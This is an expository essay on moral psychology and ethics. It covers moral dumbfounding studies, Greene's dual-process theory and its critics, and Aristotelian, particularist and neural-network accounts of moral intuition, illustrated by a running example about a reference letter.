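Most people who hear about Julie and Mark probably suspect that sex between the siblings will end badly. In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) asked 24 students to rate how believable they found parts of the story, from 0 to 100. The students readily believed that the siblings would keep the secret (average 83). But the claim that the sex would not damage the relationship averaged only 25, and the claim that it would have no bad consequences for the pair or those close to them averaged 20. If these students condemned Julie and Mark, they had an ordinary reason to do so, because they expected harm.

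Royzman and colleagues then ran a version of the original interview with another 28 students, 21 of whom disapproved. The students chose their reasons from a list and could add their own. The interviewer went through the precautions that Julie and Mark had taken, and said it was a given that no harm had occurred or would occur. Nobody changed their verdict. The average number of reasons chosen from the list fell from about two to about 0.3, and 15 of the 21 disapproving students at some point chose the option that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. Most of them would have been counted as dumbfounded in the 2000 study.

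At the end, however, Royzman and colleagues asked the students what they actually believed. All 21 said they couldn't believe there would be no bad consequences. When the experimenters pointed out that the students had dropped their reasons while still expecting harm, about a third couldn't explain why. Most of the rest said they had felt pressed to drop their reasons or had thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm would follow.

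The students had even abandoned reasons that the interviewer's argument didn't address. Many had said that the act *could* have caused harm, which is true even if it caused none. For much the same reason, we criticise a drunk driver who gets home safely. Ten students had objected that incest breaks a moral rule, and seven of them went on to say that they had no strong reason. So a person may say she has no reasons because she has none, or because the conversation seems to exclude the ones she has.

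In a third study, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who had no reasons for their moral judgement. They surveyed 53 students several times over a semester, asking whether breaking a moral norm is wrong when nobody is harmed, and whether what Julie and Mark did was truly harmless. Only 14 students thought both that harmless acts are acceptable and that this act was harmless. Four of the 14 had condemned it. In interviews, one of these four changed her verdict, one gave up the principle that harmless acts are acceptable, and one explained that he had only been reporting what society thinks. Only one of the 53 students kept condemning the act without any reason.

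This figure may understate how common dumbfounding is, because 39 of the 53 students had reasons to condemn the act and ten of the others did not condemn it, so none of these students could have qualified. Comparing the students with and without reasons is more informative, and shows that verdicts matched reasons quite closely. Of the 14 students with no reason to condemn the act, 4 (29%) did so, compared with about 32 (82%) of the 39 who had reasons. The students' beliefs about harm to the relationship also predicted their verdicts better than their disgust did.

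But this is only a correlation, and Kohlberg's critics had already objected to relying on correlations. The students may have condemned Julie and Mark first and expected them to suffer as a result. Royzman and colleagues accept that this may happen, since other researchers have found that people quickly infer harm wherever they see wrongdoing. Haidt had listed attempts to change the facts of a story among the signs of after-the-fact reasoning. So Royzman treats the remark "it would ruin their relationship" as a sincere reason, but Haidt could treat it as a rationalisation.

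Experimenters can investigate whether reasons affect verdicts by changing the reasons and seeing whether the verdicts change. In *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, Stanley and colleagues (2019) drew some participants' attention to harms that could have occurred but did not, and those participants judged the acts more severely. Concern about harm was therefore affecting the verdict, not just following from it, which is difficult to reconcile with the view that reasons play no part in judgement. It is easier to reconcile with Haidt's view that intuition does the judging, because the risk of harm could be one of the features that intuition responds to, and a person can respond to a good reason without reasoning step by step.

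The cockroach task raises another doubt, about who decides what counts as a reason. The experimenters took students to be dumbfounded when they refused the juice although the insect was sterile. Royzman and colleagues reply that not wanting to drink something revolting is a good reason not to drink it. They make a similar point about incest. Haidt himself later treated purity as a moral value for many people, and some of them could appeal to it to condemn a disgusting act. But his interviewers had told students that disgust doesn't make an act wrong.

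*Moral Dumbfounding*, a set of teaching notes, defends the original study. Its lecturer is unconvinced by Royzman and colleagues because they did not test Haidt's prediction that harmless offences would produce more dumbfounding than harmful ones. They didn't test it, but the comparison wouldn't settle much. In Heinz's story, both the theft and the wife's death are harms that an interviewer can't argue away, so students still have plenty to say after losing a point or two.

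### Stricter counts

The psychologist Cillian McHugh has tried to measure dumbfounding by fixed criteria, under which a person either admits to having no reason or offers only an unsupported declaration, such as "it's just wrong". In *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (2017), McHugh, McGann and colleagues first interviewed people about four scenarios, challenging their reasons as Haidt's team had. People admitted to having no reasons in 17% of cases and relied on unsupported declarations in another 9%.

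The researchers then used a computer task. When one of the possible answers was an unsupported declaration, a large share of participants picked it. When that option was replaced with an admission of having no reason, the share fell to 20% among college students and 16% among people recruited online. Also counting participants who wrote unsupported declarations raised these figures to 32% and 24%.

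People appear more willing to say that something is just wrong than to say that they have no reason for thinking so, and estimates of dumbfounding depend heavily on whether "it's just wrong" counts as a reason. Royzman and colleagues think it often does. When they asked the six students who had made such remarks to elaborate, all of them could give a short argument: incest breaks a moral rule, this was incest, so it was wrong.

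McHugh replies that people do not reliably state the principles that supposedly govern their judgements, or apply them consistently from one context to another. He reports both findings in his doctoral thesis, *It's wrong but I can't explain why!* (2018), and he and his colleagues also took up the question in *Reasons or rationalizations*. Someone who condemns Julie and Mark on the grounds that they might have been hurt should also object to other activities in which people might be hurt. If she doesn't, the principle probably didn't produce her verdict, though she may just be applying it carelessly.

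McHugh's rates are well below the 68% of students who still condemned Julie and Mark at the end of the 2000 interviews, but much higher than 1 in 53. The 68% includes everyone who kept to the verdict, whatever reasons they still had, while the 1 in 53 excludes anyone who had a reason, even one they might not have used. The proportion of people whose verdict lacks conscious support probably lies between these two figures, but no method so far can separate a reason that produced a verdict from one that the person merely believes.

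McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Just wrong?*, tested whether dumbfounding is peculiar to Western students and found it in China, in India and in a mixed group mostly from the Middle East and North Africa. Dumbfounding does vary with the topic and the person. Haidt reports that in interviews about sexual morality, conservatives were dumbfounded more often than liberals. The two groups differed most over homosexuality and much less over consensual incest.

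Haidt's prediction about interference has had some support. In 2008 he and Björklund described a second study, missing from the original write-up, in which an attention task increased dumbfounding without changing people's verdicts or how easily the interviewer persuaded them. McHugh's thesis includes four experiments on cognitive load, and he judged the evidence for a dual-process explanation of dumbfounding to be weak overall. *Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task* (2023), a later preregistered study, gives more support to the idea that giving reasons takes mental capacity. Kohlberg also thought reasoning took effort, but he would expect load to impair verdicts as well, so the results for verdicts matter more.

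People may also be judging a person's character rather than the act. The psychologists Uhlmann and Zhu suggest that a harmless but offensive act can be strong evidence of bad character even when the act itself is not very wrong. For example, a man who has sex with a dead chicken hurts nobody, but most people would be wary of having him as a neighbour. If an interviewer asks only about the act, someone who objects to the man's character may struggle to defend her judgement even though she has a reason for it.

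### Choosing what to feel

Even if intuition produces moral judgements in the moment, as Haidt claims, reasoning could still matter earlier by shaping those intuitions. The psychologists David Pizarro and Paul Bloom made this objection in a 2003 reply to Haidt. They argued that people can change how they interpret a situation, and so what they feel about it, and can also control which situations they encounter.

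Ruth knows that she is soft on her friends. Before answering Tom, she might make herself reread the job advertisement and picture the person who will read her reference. She may then reach her verdict by feeling, without any argument, but she has chosen what the feeling would respond to. Similarly, someone who concludes that she cares too little about animals might visit a slaughterhouse, expecting the visit to change her reactions permanently. With enough practice the new reaction might become automatic, as searching for letters did for Shiffrin and Schneider's participants.

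Haidt answered that this happens, but not often. He had already allowed for it in his 2001 paper, through a private link in which reflection brings up a new intuition. His example was abortion, which may feel wrong to someone thinking about the fetus but right when they think about the woman. He thought people rarely seek out such shifts alone and more often get them from talking to others, and he noted that lessons in thinking skills show little effect outside the classroom.

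However, how often people reason before a verdict may be the wrong measure here. If Ruth decides once to move to a different town, take up nursing or stop reading a certain newspaper, she may alter thousands of later intuitions without reasoning about each one. Haidt could respond that an intuition probably prompted the decision too, since people who visit slaughterhouses for moral reasons tend to be uneasy about meat already. Neither side has the evidence to settle this, because that would require following people's reflections and reactions over years, not through a single interview.

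### Reasoning for an audience

In 2011, the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber tried to explain why humans can reason at all if private reasoning is so prone to defending what a person already thinks. They proposed that reasoning evolved mainly for arguing with other people. Humans depend on what others tell them, but others may be mistaken or lying, so listeners need to be careful about what they accept. A speaker who isn't trusted can give reasons, which listeners can check instead of relying on the speaker's honesty.

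On this account, we should expect people to look mainly for arguments on their own side, because speakers need those. They can also start with weak arguments and improve them if someone objects. When Ruth reasons alone, nobody objects, so she may stop at the first argument that seems good enough. Private rationalisation then happens when people use an ability suited to debate but have no opponent.

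Mercier and Sperber expect people to be better at judging other people's arguments than at producing their own. Their best-known evidence comes from a logic puzzle in which people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. Only about one person in ten solves it alone, but well over half do after discussing it in small groups. Haidt thinks that arguments persuade mostly by triggering new feelings in the listener, whereas Mercier and Sperber think listeners respond to whether an argument is good. In their 2017 book they add that recognising a good reason is itself a kind of intuition, so even a step-by-step argument depends on intuition at each step.

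The evolutionary claim is hard to test directly, since a bias towards one's own side could have other causes, such as people more easily remembering whatever fits their current thought. The card puzzle is also an easy case for discussion, because it has a right answer and a person who finds it can show the others why it is right. Haidt expects less from moral discussion. He thinks two people will probably converge if at least one of them starts without a strong intuition, but if both feel strongly and disagree, as in many arguments about abortion, they may end up further apart than they started.

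## The view that reasoning should correct intuition

Greene agrees with Haidt that intuition produces most everyday moral verdicts and that people often rationalise them afterwards. But he thinks people can also reason their way to a different verdict, and that they should do so more often on some moral problems.

### Automatic settings and manual mode

Greene compares the moral mind to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. Automatic settings such as "portrait" and "landscape" are efficient because the photographer only has to press one button. In manual mode the photographer adjusts everything by hand, which is slow but flexible enough to allow pictures that the manufacturer never planned for. A photographer who knows when to use each does better than one who has only one of them.

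Greene (2010), in *Notes on “The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience” by Selim Berker*, illustrates the automatic and manual modes of moral thinking with one story. A woman sees children setting fire to a stray dog and knows at once, through an automatic setting, that it is wrong. Her vegetarian friend then argues that pigs on factory farms suffer as much as the dog did, and that enjoying a pork sandwich is no better an excuse than the children's enjoyment. The woman looks for a relevant difference, and her friend disputes each one she finds. They are now in manual mode, applying rules and checking judgements for consistency. The woman may give up pork, though she will probably still like it, because people can override their automatic settings but cannot switch them off.

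Comparing intuitions to a camera's automatic settings is misleading in one respect, because the settings are fixed at the factory, whereas people's intuitions change with experience. Greene (2017), in *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, therefore prefers the comparison to a smart camera, which adjusts its settings according to which photos its owner keeps. But the settings still can't change at the moment the owner takes a picture. Similarly, years of experience may have shaped a person's horror at pushing a man off a bridge, but the horror will not go away when she hears that the push would save five people.

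Greene explains this inflexibility with an experiment on rats. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenters take it out, feed it until it no longer wants food, and put it back. Under some conditions the rat starts pressing again, because training has attached a good feeling to the pressing itself. A rat that relied on a mental model in which pressing leads to food would not press, because it doesn't want the food. Following the psychologists Fiery Cushman and Molly Crockett, Greene thinks many moral intuitions resemble this habit, because a bad feeling is attached to an act such as pushing someone, whatever the act would achieve in a given case.

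### Two kinds of verdict

Greene's theory links each mode to one of the two verdicts in sacrificial dilemmas. In Footbridge, the thought of pushing the man triggers an automatic emotional response, and people who follow it give the deontological verdict. People who rely on the conscious thought that five deaths are worse than one give the utilitarian verdict. Diverting the trolley in Switch triggers a much weaker response, so most people compare the number of deaths.

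Greene distinguishes two senses of "intuition" in reply to the objection that approving of the diversion in Switch feels just as immediate as refusing to push in Footbridge. Philosophers use the word for roughly any natural, untutored judgement, while psychologists use it for a judgement whose workings the person cannot inspect. An eight-year-old, for example, can tell men's faces from women's without knowing which features she is using. Approving of the diversion is natural, but people know why they approve. People who refuse to push can usually see the case for pushing, but often cannot say why Footbridge should differ from Switch.

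This evidence is suggestive but weak on its own. A person who says "five is more than one" may have approved for some other reason and thought of the arithmetic afterwards. Haidt raised the same doubt about Kohlberg's interviews. Greene also relies on brain imaging, studies of patients with damage to emotional areas of the brain, and experiments with cognitive load.

Ruth's six lines are an awkward case for the theory because she worked through them step by step but relied on a duty not to mislead people, without adding up anyone's welfare. Greene accepts that people reason from duties, but he thinks the duties come from their feelings, which their reasoning then puts in order. He would regard Ruth's line 4, that misleading people who rely on you is normally wrong, as an automatic response put into words.

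### Hare's archangel

In *Moral Thinking* (1981), the English philosopher R. M. Hare gave the best-known version of the view that people should live by intuition and use reasoning to supervise it. At what he called the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles from their upbringing, such as keeping promises, and feel guilty when they break them. At the critical level, a person works out what to do from the facts and the logic of moral words. Hare argued that critical thinking leads to utilitarianism, because a person who really makes a moral judgement has to give everybody's preferences the same weight as her own.

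Hare imagined two extreme characters. The archangel knows everything, thinks instantly and has no bias, so he has no use for intuitions. The "prole" cannot think critically at all and depends on intuitions acquired from others. Real people are a mixture of the two. One job of critical thinking is to choose which intuitions people should have, and Hare thought an archangel would choose those whose general acceptance would do the most good.

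A utilitarian may have reason to encourage intuitions that are not themselves utilitarian. Suppose that ten friends ask Ruth for a misleading reference over her career. Giving one would do 10 units of good in one case and 10 units of harm in each of the other nine. If she always refuses, her total is 0. If she decides case by case and is right 70% of the time, she gains 7 on average from the good case and loses 27 from the others, a total of −20. She would have to be right more than 90% of the time to do better than always refusing. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a utilitarian could want Ruth to feel that misleading an employer is simply wrong. Freiman's *How Neuroscience Can Vindicate Moral Intuition* draws on recent psychology to make a similar case that, even if utilitarian reasoning is the better way to find the correct moral standard, intuition may be the best way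 to meet that standard in personal conduct.

Hare's two levels also give utilitarians a reply to cases like Footbridge. A good upbringing instils a horror of killing, because in real life killing almost never saves five people. We should expect someone brought up this way to feel that horror even in an imaginary case where it does, and the feeling is no evidence against utilitarianism. Greene says he has no quarrel with utilitarians of Hare's type. But Hare warned that people who reason in the heat of the moment tend to make exceptions for themselves, and he wanted them to do most of their critical thinking at calmer times. Greene puts more weight on recognising, when a problem arises, that it calls for manual mode.

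### Intuitions with a suspect origin

The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer, who studied under Hare, used Greene's early findings to argue for a harsher view of intuition. In "Ethics and Intuitions" (2005), he pointed out that for most of human evolution people lived in small groups and could hurt one another only at close quarters, by hitting, strangling or using a stick or stone. They developed immediate emotional responses to this kind of violence, but not to killing someone with a railway switch, which has been possible for only about two hundred years. Singer argued that the age of a method of killing makes no moral difference, and concluded that we should ignore our reaction to Footbridge. He also rejected John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, in which philosophers adjust principles and judgements about cases until they fit each other, because he thought it gave such reactions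 too much authority.

An experiment that Greene and his colleagues published in 2009 supports part of Singer's argument. Separate groups of people judged four versions of Footbridge, and these proportions approved of killing the man:

| How the man falls | Approved |
|---|---|
| The agent pushes him by hand | 31% |
| The agent pushes him with a pole | 33% |
| The agent opens a trapdoor with a switch next to him | 59% |
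| The agent opens the trapdoor with a switch elsewhere | 63% |

People's verdicts on the Footbridge cases depend on whether the agent's muscles supply the force that moves the man, which Greene calls personal force. Touching the man makes little difference, and neither does distance. Allowing for people's reported expectations, such as doubt that a push would really stop the trolley, reduced the difference between Switch and the standard Footbridge by only about 10%. Almost nobody thinks that personal force matters morally, so Greene concludes that these verdicts are at least somewhat unreliable.

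### Berker's objection

In *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009), the philosopher Selim Berker doubts that any of this research could settle a moral question. He first rejects three arguments against deontological judgements. Their origin in emotion is not enough to discredit them, because many philosophers regard emotions as a way of noticing what matters. We can call them products of a sloppy mental shortcut only if we already know the right answers, as we do in puzzles about probability. An argument from their evolutionary origin would also discredit mathematics, since our capacity for it evolved too. Singer hoped to separate judgements with a rational basis from those we owe to evolution and culture, but Berker replies that a judgement can belong to both groups.

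Berker thinks Greene and Singer's best argument is that deontological intuitions respond to morally irrelevant features. He says the brain findings add nothing even to this argument. If we know that people's verdicts depend on how "up close and personal" a killing is, and we agree that this doesn't matter morally, we already have a reason to distrust the verdicts, whichever parts of the brain are active. The argument depends on a moral premise, which philosophers reach without experiments.

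Greene agrees that he needs a moral premise but denies that this makes the science irrelevant. Suppose research shows that the defendant's race influences juries in death penalty cases. To conclude that some of their decisions are unfair, we also need the premise that race ought not to matter. The research does not supply that premise, but without it we would not know that race was influencing the juries. This is a good defence of the psychology. Greene concedes a good deal about the brain scans, however, since he says that they matter only as evidence for his psychological theory, which other evidence could support equally well.

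Berker has another objection that is harder to answer. A deontologist can say that utilitarian reasoning also goes wrong, by ignoring something that matters, such as the fact that the man on the bridge is a separate person who gets nothing in return for his death. Greene replies that counting lives cannot explain the effect of personal force, because the count is the same in all four versions. This is true, but it shows only that counting lives avoids one particular mistake. A rule of always saving the tallest person would avoid it too. Testing whether a method responds to irrelevant features doesn't show whether it ignores a relevant one.

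The experiment also leaves much of the opposition to killing the man unexplained. 69% of people did not approve of pushing him by hand, and 37% still did not approve when a distant switch was used. Personal force therefore accounts for a little under half of the opposition. Greene's team found that people also respond to whether a death is a means to saving others or only a side effect, a distinction that many philosophers think matters. Greene suspects that it is a by-product of how the mind represents actions. He hopes that every influence pushing people away from utilitarian verdicts will eventually turn out to be irrelevant.

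### The argument from cognitive miracles

Greene (2014), in *Beyond point-and-shoot morality*, offers a more general argument, which doesn't require a list of the features that each intuition responds to. Its steps are roughly these:

1. Deontological verdicts come mainly from automatic emotional responses, and utilitarian verdicts mainly from conscious reasoning.
2. Automatic responses work well only when trial and error has shaped them, through genes, culture or personal experience.
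3. An unfamiliar problem is one with which we have too little experience of any of these kinds.
4. So it would be a "cognitive miracle" if our automatic responses to unfamiliar problems were reliably good (from 2 and 3).
5. So on unfamiliar problems we ought to rely less on automatic responses and more on manual mode (from 4).
6. Many of the moral problems that divide people are unfamiliar.
7. So on those problems we ought to trust utilitarian verdicts more than deontological ones (from 1, 5 and 6).

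Greene illustrates the three kinds of experience with fears. Genes may incline people to fear snakes, culture teaches them to fear guns that have never hurt them, and a child learns to fear a hot stove by touching it. Climate change is unfamiliar in his sense, however often we hear about it, because humanity is still making its first attempt to deal with it. He adds that line 4 holds whatever standard we use for a good answer. A Kantian and a utilitarian could both accept it, so it is a better starting point than a claim about what matters in Footbridge.

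The step from 4 to 5 is the weak one, because even if automatic responses are bad at unfamiliar problems, manual mode may be bad at them too. Sackris and Dale (2024) argue that even if Greene is right about the two systems, nothing clearly favours one over the other.

Suppose that on a new yes/no question Ruth's intuition is no better than a coin toss. On the earlier assumptions, an argument of ten steps, each 95% reliable, would be right about 80% of the time. But the question's newness may also make her reasoning less reliable. If it lowers the reliability of each step to 70%, the argument is right only about 51% of the time. Greene's best reason for preferring manual mode is its flexibility, the same advantage that Musslick and Cohen see in controlled processing. That flexibility is a real advantage, but only for someone who has the relevant facts and a fairly short argument.

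### Where reasoning gets its premises

Other critics say that manual mode can't be used to judge intuition from the outside, because reasoning has to start from something. Greene accepts a version of this. "Reason by itself doesn't have any ends, or goals," he told Harvard Magazine. To get from "five is more than one" to a verdict, a person has to care whether people live and think that each life counts equally. If her only support for these starting points is that they seem obvious, her position looks much like Ruth's with line 4.

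Greene replies that everyone shares the utilitarian's starting point, which is that an act with better consequences is better, other things being equal. This helps him less than it seems to, because utilitarians also believe that *only* consequences matter, and not everyone accepts that. A deontologist accepts the starting point and adds rights and duties to it. To reject these additions, the utilitarian needs some reason to distrust the intuitions behind them, and so has to return to the evidence that those intuitions are unreliable.

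Greene also thinks deontologists depend on intuition more than utilitarians do. A utilitarian can accept that her theory has unpleasant implications and discount the feelings that count against it. Deontologists can reject a particular intuition but not intuitions in general, because they build their theories to fit them. As evidence, he cites a study in which philosophers and other people judged cases resembling Switch and Footbridge in different orders. The order affected both groups' verdicts. It also affected whether the philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect, the principle that it is harder to justify causing harm as a means than causing it as a side effect. They had apparently adjusted the principle to suit the verdicts they had just given.

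In *Moral Implications from Cognitive (Neuro)Science*, Lott (2016) replies that philosophers have defended the doctrine on other grounds. Warren Quinn, for example, argued that someone who harms a person as a means treats him as material for her own plans, which is not how free and equal people should treat each other. Lott thinks that if a defence like this succeeds, we should accept the doctrine no matter where our intuitions came from, and if every such defence fails, we should doubt it without needing evidence from psychology.

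This is too quick. Many philosophers treat a strong intuition as some evidence even when they have no further defence to offer, much as people trust a clear memory that they can't confirm. If Ruth found out that she feels uneasy about every request that arrives before breakfast, she would reasonably give less weight to her unease about Tom's, even though she would have learned nothing about references. Lott is right, however, that Greene has to answer Quinn's argument itself and can't dismiss it by explaining why people find its conclusion attractive.

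Greene (2016) makes a more modest claim for the science than his earlier work did. He says that understanding how we judge can reveal conflicts among moral beliefs we already hold, and he denies that he is deriving moral conclusions from psychology. He calls this "double-wide" reflective equilibrium, in which we balance principles and verdicts against each other, as Rawls proposed, but also consider what we know about the processes that produced them. The method is sensible, though it gives up the idea of judging intuition from outside our moral beliefs.

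### What counts as unfamiliar

Greene's conclusion also depends on being able to tell which problems are unfamiliar. Dale (2020), in *Neurons and normativity*, argues that there is no useful way to draw this line. If any relevant experience makes a problem familiar, then no problem is unfamiliar. Greene's example of something unfamiliar is learning to drive, but a learner already knows how to judge distances and read signs, and has probably spent years as a passenger. If a problem is familiar only when it closely matches earlier ones, then hardly any problem is familiar, because the people and circumstances always differ.

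Another difficulty is that Greene defines unfamiliar problems as those with which we have *inadequate* experience. To know whether our experience was adequate, we would need to know whether the intuitions it produced are any good, but that is what we hoped to find out by asking whether the problem was familiar.

He offers two rough signs to get around this. A problem is probably unfamiliar if it arose from recent cultural developments, or if people disagree about what to do even though they agree on the facts. In such a disagreement at least one side's intuitions must be wrong, and without an independent way to tell which, both sides should trust theirs less. But people have disagreed about war and punishment for thousands of years, so the second sign would count some very old problems as unfamiliar. Disagreement doesn't obviously favour manual mode either, since philosophers who reason carefully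 still disagree.

Footbridge fits the first sign badly, because people have been shoving others to their deaths for a long time. Greene better explains what is strange about the case. In ordinary life, violence towards an innocent person almost always makes things worse, and people's feelings have adapted to that. Footbridge reverses this usual connection between the act and its results, so the feeling gives "the right answers to the wrong questions". This suggests a more practical test than counting experiences, which is to ask whether the act still has the kind of effects it had in the situations where people learned to feel as they do about it. If employers do not rely on letters that only confirm dates, Ruth has a specific reason to distrust any reluctance about writing one for Tom, without having to decide whether the request as a whole is familiar.

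This test won't settle every case, since people can disagree about which effects of an act are important. A deontologist may say that the push still uses a man's body without his consent, which is what made violence wrong in the first place.

### Without the utilitarian conclusion

Only the first and last lines of the 2014 argument mention utilitarian verdicts, and the link between reasoning and those verdicts is the most contested part of Greene's theory. Dale and Gawronski report in *Brains, trains, and ethical claims* that many cognitive scientists have rejected the theory on empirical grounds. Without the link, Greene's argument still supports relying less on immediate feelings and more on explicit reasoning when a problem is new in a way that matters, though it doesn't establish which moral principles to reason from. This advice is useful in fields such as medicine, where technology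 keeps creating new choices, and Blumenthal-Barby applies Greene's argument to that field in *Cognitive (neuro)science and bioethics*.

Greene's favourite example, which is also Singer's, shows how much difference it makes to correct an intuition. Most people feel that they must save a child drowning in front of them, but feel much less obliged to give money that would save a child in a distant country. Greene thinks the feeling misleads us, because humans did not evolve in a world where they could easily save faraway strangers. One of his students found that people's judgements about helping depend on mere distance. A utilitarian who reasons it through will conclude that distance doesn't matter. Someone who believes in a duty of rescue may conclude the same, because she will find it hard to explain why distance should weaken the duty. The two will still disagree about how much to give. The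 utilitarian has to keep giving until another donation would hurt her as much as it helps someone else, while the believer in duties may decide that she has done her share.

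## The view that moral knowledge is trained perception

Greene wants reasoning to correct intuition when a problem is unfamiliar, and Haidt thinks reasoning mostly defends intuition. A much older tradition regards intuition as the main form of moral knowledge, which neither of them does. On this view, a person with the right upbringing and experience can see what a situation requires, much as a good nurse can see that a patient is getting worse. Any rules the person could state would be a rough summary of what they see.

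### Aristotle on habit

The tradition goes back to Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, from the fourth century BC. Aristotle thought people acquire virtues as they acquire crafts. They become builders by building, lyre players by playing the lyre, and just by doing just acts. But someone can do a just act without being just, as someone can produce a grammatical sentence by luck or with a friend's help without knowing grammar. A just person also knows what she is doing, chooses the act for its own sake and acts from a settled character.

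Aristotle thinks rules cannot replace practice because they fit particular cases only loosely. A doctor or a navigator has to consider what suits the occasion, and so does anyone deciding how to behave. Anyone can get angry, for example, but it is hard to be angry with the right person, to the right extent and at the right time. Reasoning can't easily determine how far someone may stray from this before deserving blame, so Aristotle concludes that "the decision rests with perception".

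Aristotle did accept some rules. He thought that theft, adultery and murder are always wrong, and that it would be absurd to look for the right occasion to commit them.

### What a code leaves out

In *Virtue and Reason*, the philosopher John McDowell (1979) turned Aristotle's remarks into an argument. A kind person reliably does the kind thing and, unlike a lioness defending her cubs, does it because the situation requires it. So she must be able to tell when it does, and McDowell calls this ability a sort of perceptual capacity. Suppose she is about to leave for a party when she learns that a friend is in trouble and would welcome company. She cares about both the party and her friend, but the friend's trouble stands out to her as the fact to act on, so she stays with her friend.

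A kind person must also be able to tell when sparing someone's feelings would be wrong because another person has a right to something. McDowell infers that virtue is a single ability to recognise what a situation requires, and that "kindness" and "fairness" are names for some of the ways it shows itself, not for separate abilities.

Could anyone write down what this person knows? McDowell thinks not, for roughly these reasons:

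1. If a set of rules captured her moral outlook, applying the rules mechanically would always give verdicts that she accepts.
2. However carefully she drafts the rules, cases will turn up in which the mechanical result strikes her as wrong.
3. She need not have changed her mind in these cases.
4. So the rules never captured her outlook (from 1, 2 and 3).

McDowell says little in defence of line 2 beyond claiming that any unprejudiced person should find it plausible. Ruth's argument about the reference gives it some support. In her fourth line, she says that misleading people is wrong "unless a stronger reason favours it", and her argument gives no way to tell which reasons are stronger. She could replace the phrase with a list of stronger reasons, beginning with saving a life, but she would never know that the list was complete. Each time she added an item, she would be relying on a judgement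 that the list did not yet contain.

Without rules, though, it is hard to see what could make her verdicts consistent. McDowell answers with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A pupil learning to add 2 writes the right numbers up to 1,000, then writes 1,004 and 1,008 and insists that he is going on as before. His earlier answers fit his odd understanding of "add 2" as well as they fit the normal one. McDowell argues that people continue in the same way because they share a sense of what counts as doing the same thing again, and that even explicit rules depend on this. This shared sense also explains how children learn from a few examples and a little talk, then cope with new cases. Graff (2024), in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, also holds that people learn properly from moral examples because they share a human form of life.

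This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that only rule-followers can be consistent. But it does not make moral judgement as secure as arithmetic, because almost everyone continues the series the same way, whereas people who grew up in the same family may disagree about abortion.

McDowell also rejects the idea that a virtuous person adds up reasons for and against. A brave person who goes to the rescue does not weigh the danger against the need for help. She does not see the danger as a reason to run away, because the need for help has silenced it. Someone who is tempted to run but resists shows only self-control, which Aristotle distinguished from virtue. In the weighted sum at the start, Ruth's loyalty to Tom counted +4 in favour of writing the reference. If McDowell is right, that entry shows that she does not see the matter quite clearly. A wiser Ruth would be just as fond of Tom but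 would not regard this as any reason to mislead his employer. But many people would think better of her for feeling some pull to do so, which makes McDowell's ideal hard to accept.

### Reasons that change sides

The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy goes further than Aristotle. As Marrone (2021) explains in *A particularistic moral mind*, Dancy's particularism holds that there are no general moral principles and that acting morally is not a matter of applying them. His main argument is that a feature that counts for an act in one case can count against it, or not count at all, in another. If I have borrowed a book from you, that is normally a reason to give it back. If I then discover that you stole it from the library, I have no reason to give it to you, not even a weak one that the library's claim outweighs. Similarly, friendship is normally a reason for Ruth to do what Tom asks. But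 an employer expects a reference to be impartial, so here their friendship might be a reason for her to let someone else write it.

In *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), Dancy distinguished two versions of this idea. In the extreme version, no feature counts for or against anything until it appears in a particular case. In the moderate version, which he prefers, a feature can count for or against an act by default, but other features of the case can reverse or cancel its effect. Killing, for instance, might count against an act by default.

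Dancy believes there are right answers to moral questions, so he needs to explain how people learn them without principles. When other philosophers pressed him on this, he suggested that artificial neural networks might show how.

### Sorting cases in one pass

A neural network consists of simple units joined by weighted connections. Each unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection and adds up the results. The simplest kind of unit sends a signal if the total reaches a threshold. Unlike a plain weighted sum, a network of these units can represent how the moral features of an act interact. For example, it can score an act's pleasure +1 and its harm −1, but add a further −2 for taking pleasure in harm.

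| Act | Right score | Score with fixed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Neither pleasure nor harm | 0 | 0 |
| Pleasure only | +1 | +1 |
| Harm only | −1 | −1 |
| Pleasure taken in harm | −2 | 0 |

No other weights will help. The second row requires a weight of +1 for pleasure and the third a weight of −1 for harm, so the fourth row has to come out at 0. Pleasure improves a harmless act but makes a harmful one worse, so no single weight can represent its effect on both.

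One extra unit solves the problem. It has a weight of 1 for each feature and a threshold of 2, so it responds only when both are present. It connects to the final sum with a weight of −2. The first three rows stay the same, and the fourth becomes 1 − 1 − 2 = −2. Units like this, between the input and the output, are called hidden units.

With 20 features there are 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible groups of three. A person checking each combination in turn would need a long time, but a layer of hidden units can check them all at once, in the time it takes to check one. The network takes in the features and produces the category in a single pass, with information flowing in one direction only, unlike in the coherence networks that some psychologists prefer. A training procedure sets the weights by giving the network examples with the correct answers and adjusting every weight slightly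 after each mistake.

The example supports Dancy's claim that a reason for an act in one case can be a reason against an act in another, but not his stronger conclusion that principles are impossible. "Pleasure counts in favour of an act unless someone takes it in another's harm" is a good principle with one exception. We could also return to fixed weights by counting innocent pleasure and cruel pleasure as separate features, at +1 and −1. Dancy's stronger conclusion would require the exceptions to be endless, or at least too many for anyone to state.

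### Moral concepts as regions

In *Rules*, the philosopher Paul Churchland argues that the brain holds its moral knowledge in the weights of its connections. He illustrates this with a small network that recognises emotions in faces. The network takes in a picture through 4,096 input units, each connected to all 80 units in a middle layer, which makes 327,680 connections. The middle layer feeds five output units, one for each emotion. The network processes the whole picture at once and discards nearly everything except what reveals the emotion.

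The pattern across the middle layer is a list of 80 numbers, so we can treat it as a point in an 80-dimensional space. As the network learns, happy faces gather in one region of this space and angry faces in another, with a typical example, or prototype, near the centre of each. The extra unit in the pleasure example similarly adds a dimension that separates cruel acts from the rest. Churchland proposes that concepts such as theft are learned regions of this kind, and that we understand a situation by placing it in one.

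In his example, a child sees Johnny slip a banana out of the lunch bag next to Michael. The child immediately sees a theft, expects Michael to be upset and tells Johnny off. The child needs no rule to do this, but the judgement may be wrong, since Michael may have stolen the banana from Johnny earlier. As more facts come in, the scene may stop fitting the first prototype and suddenly fit another.

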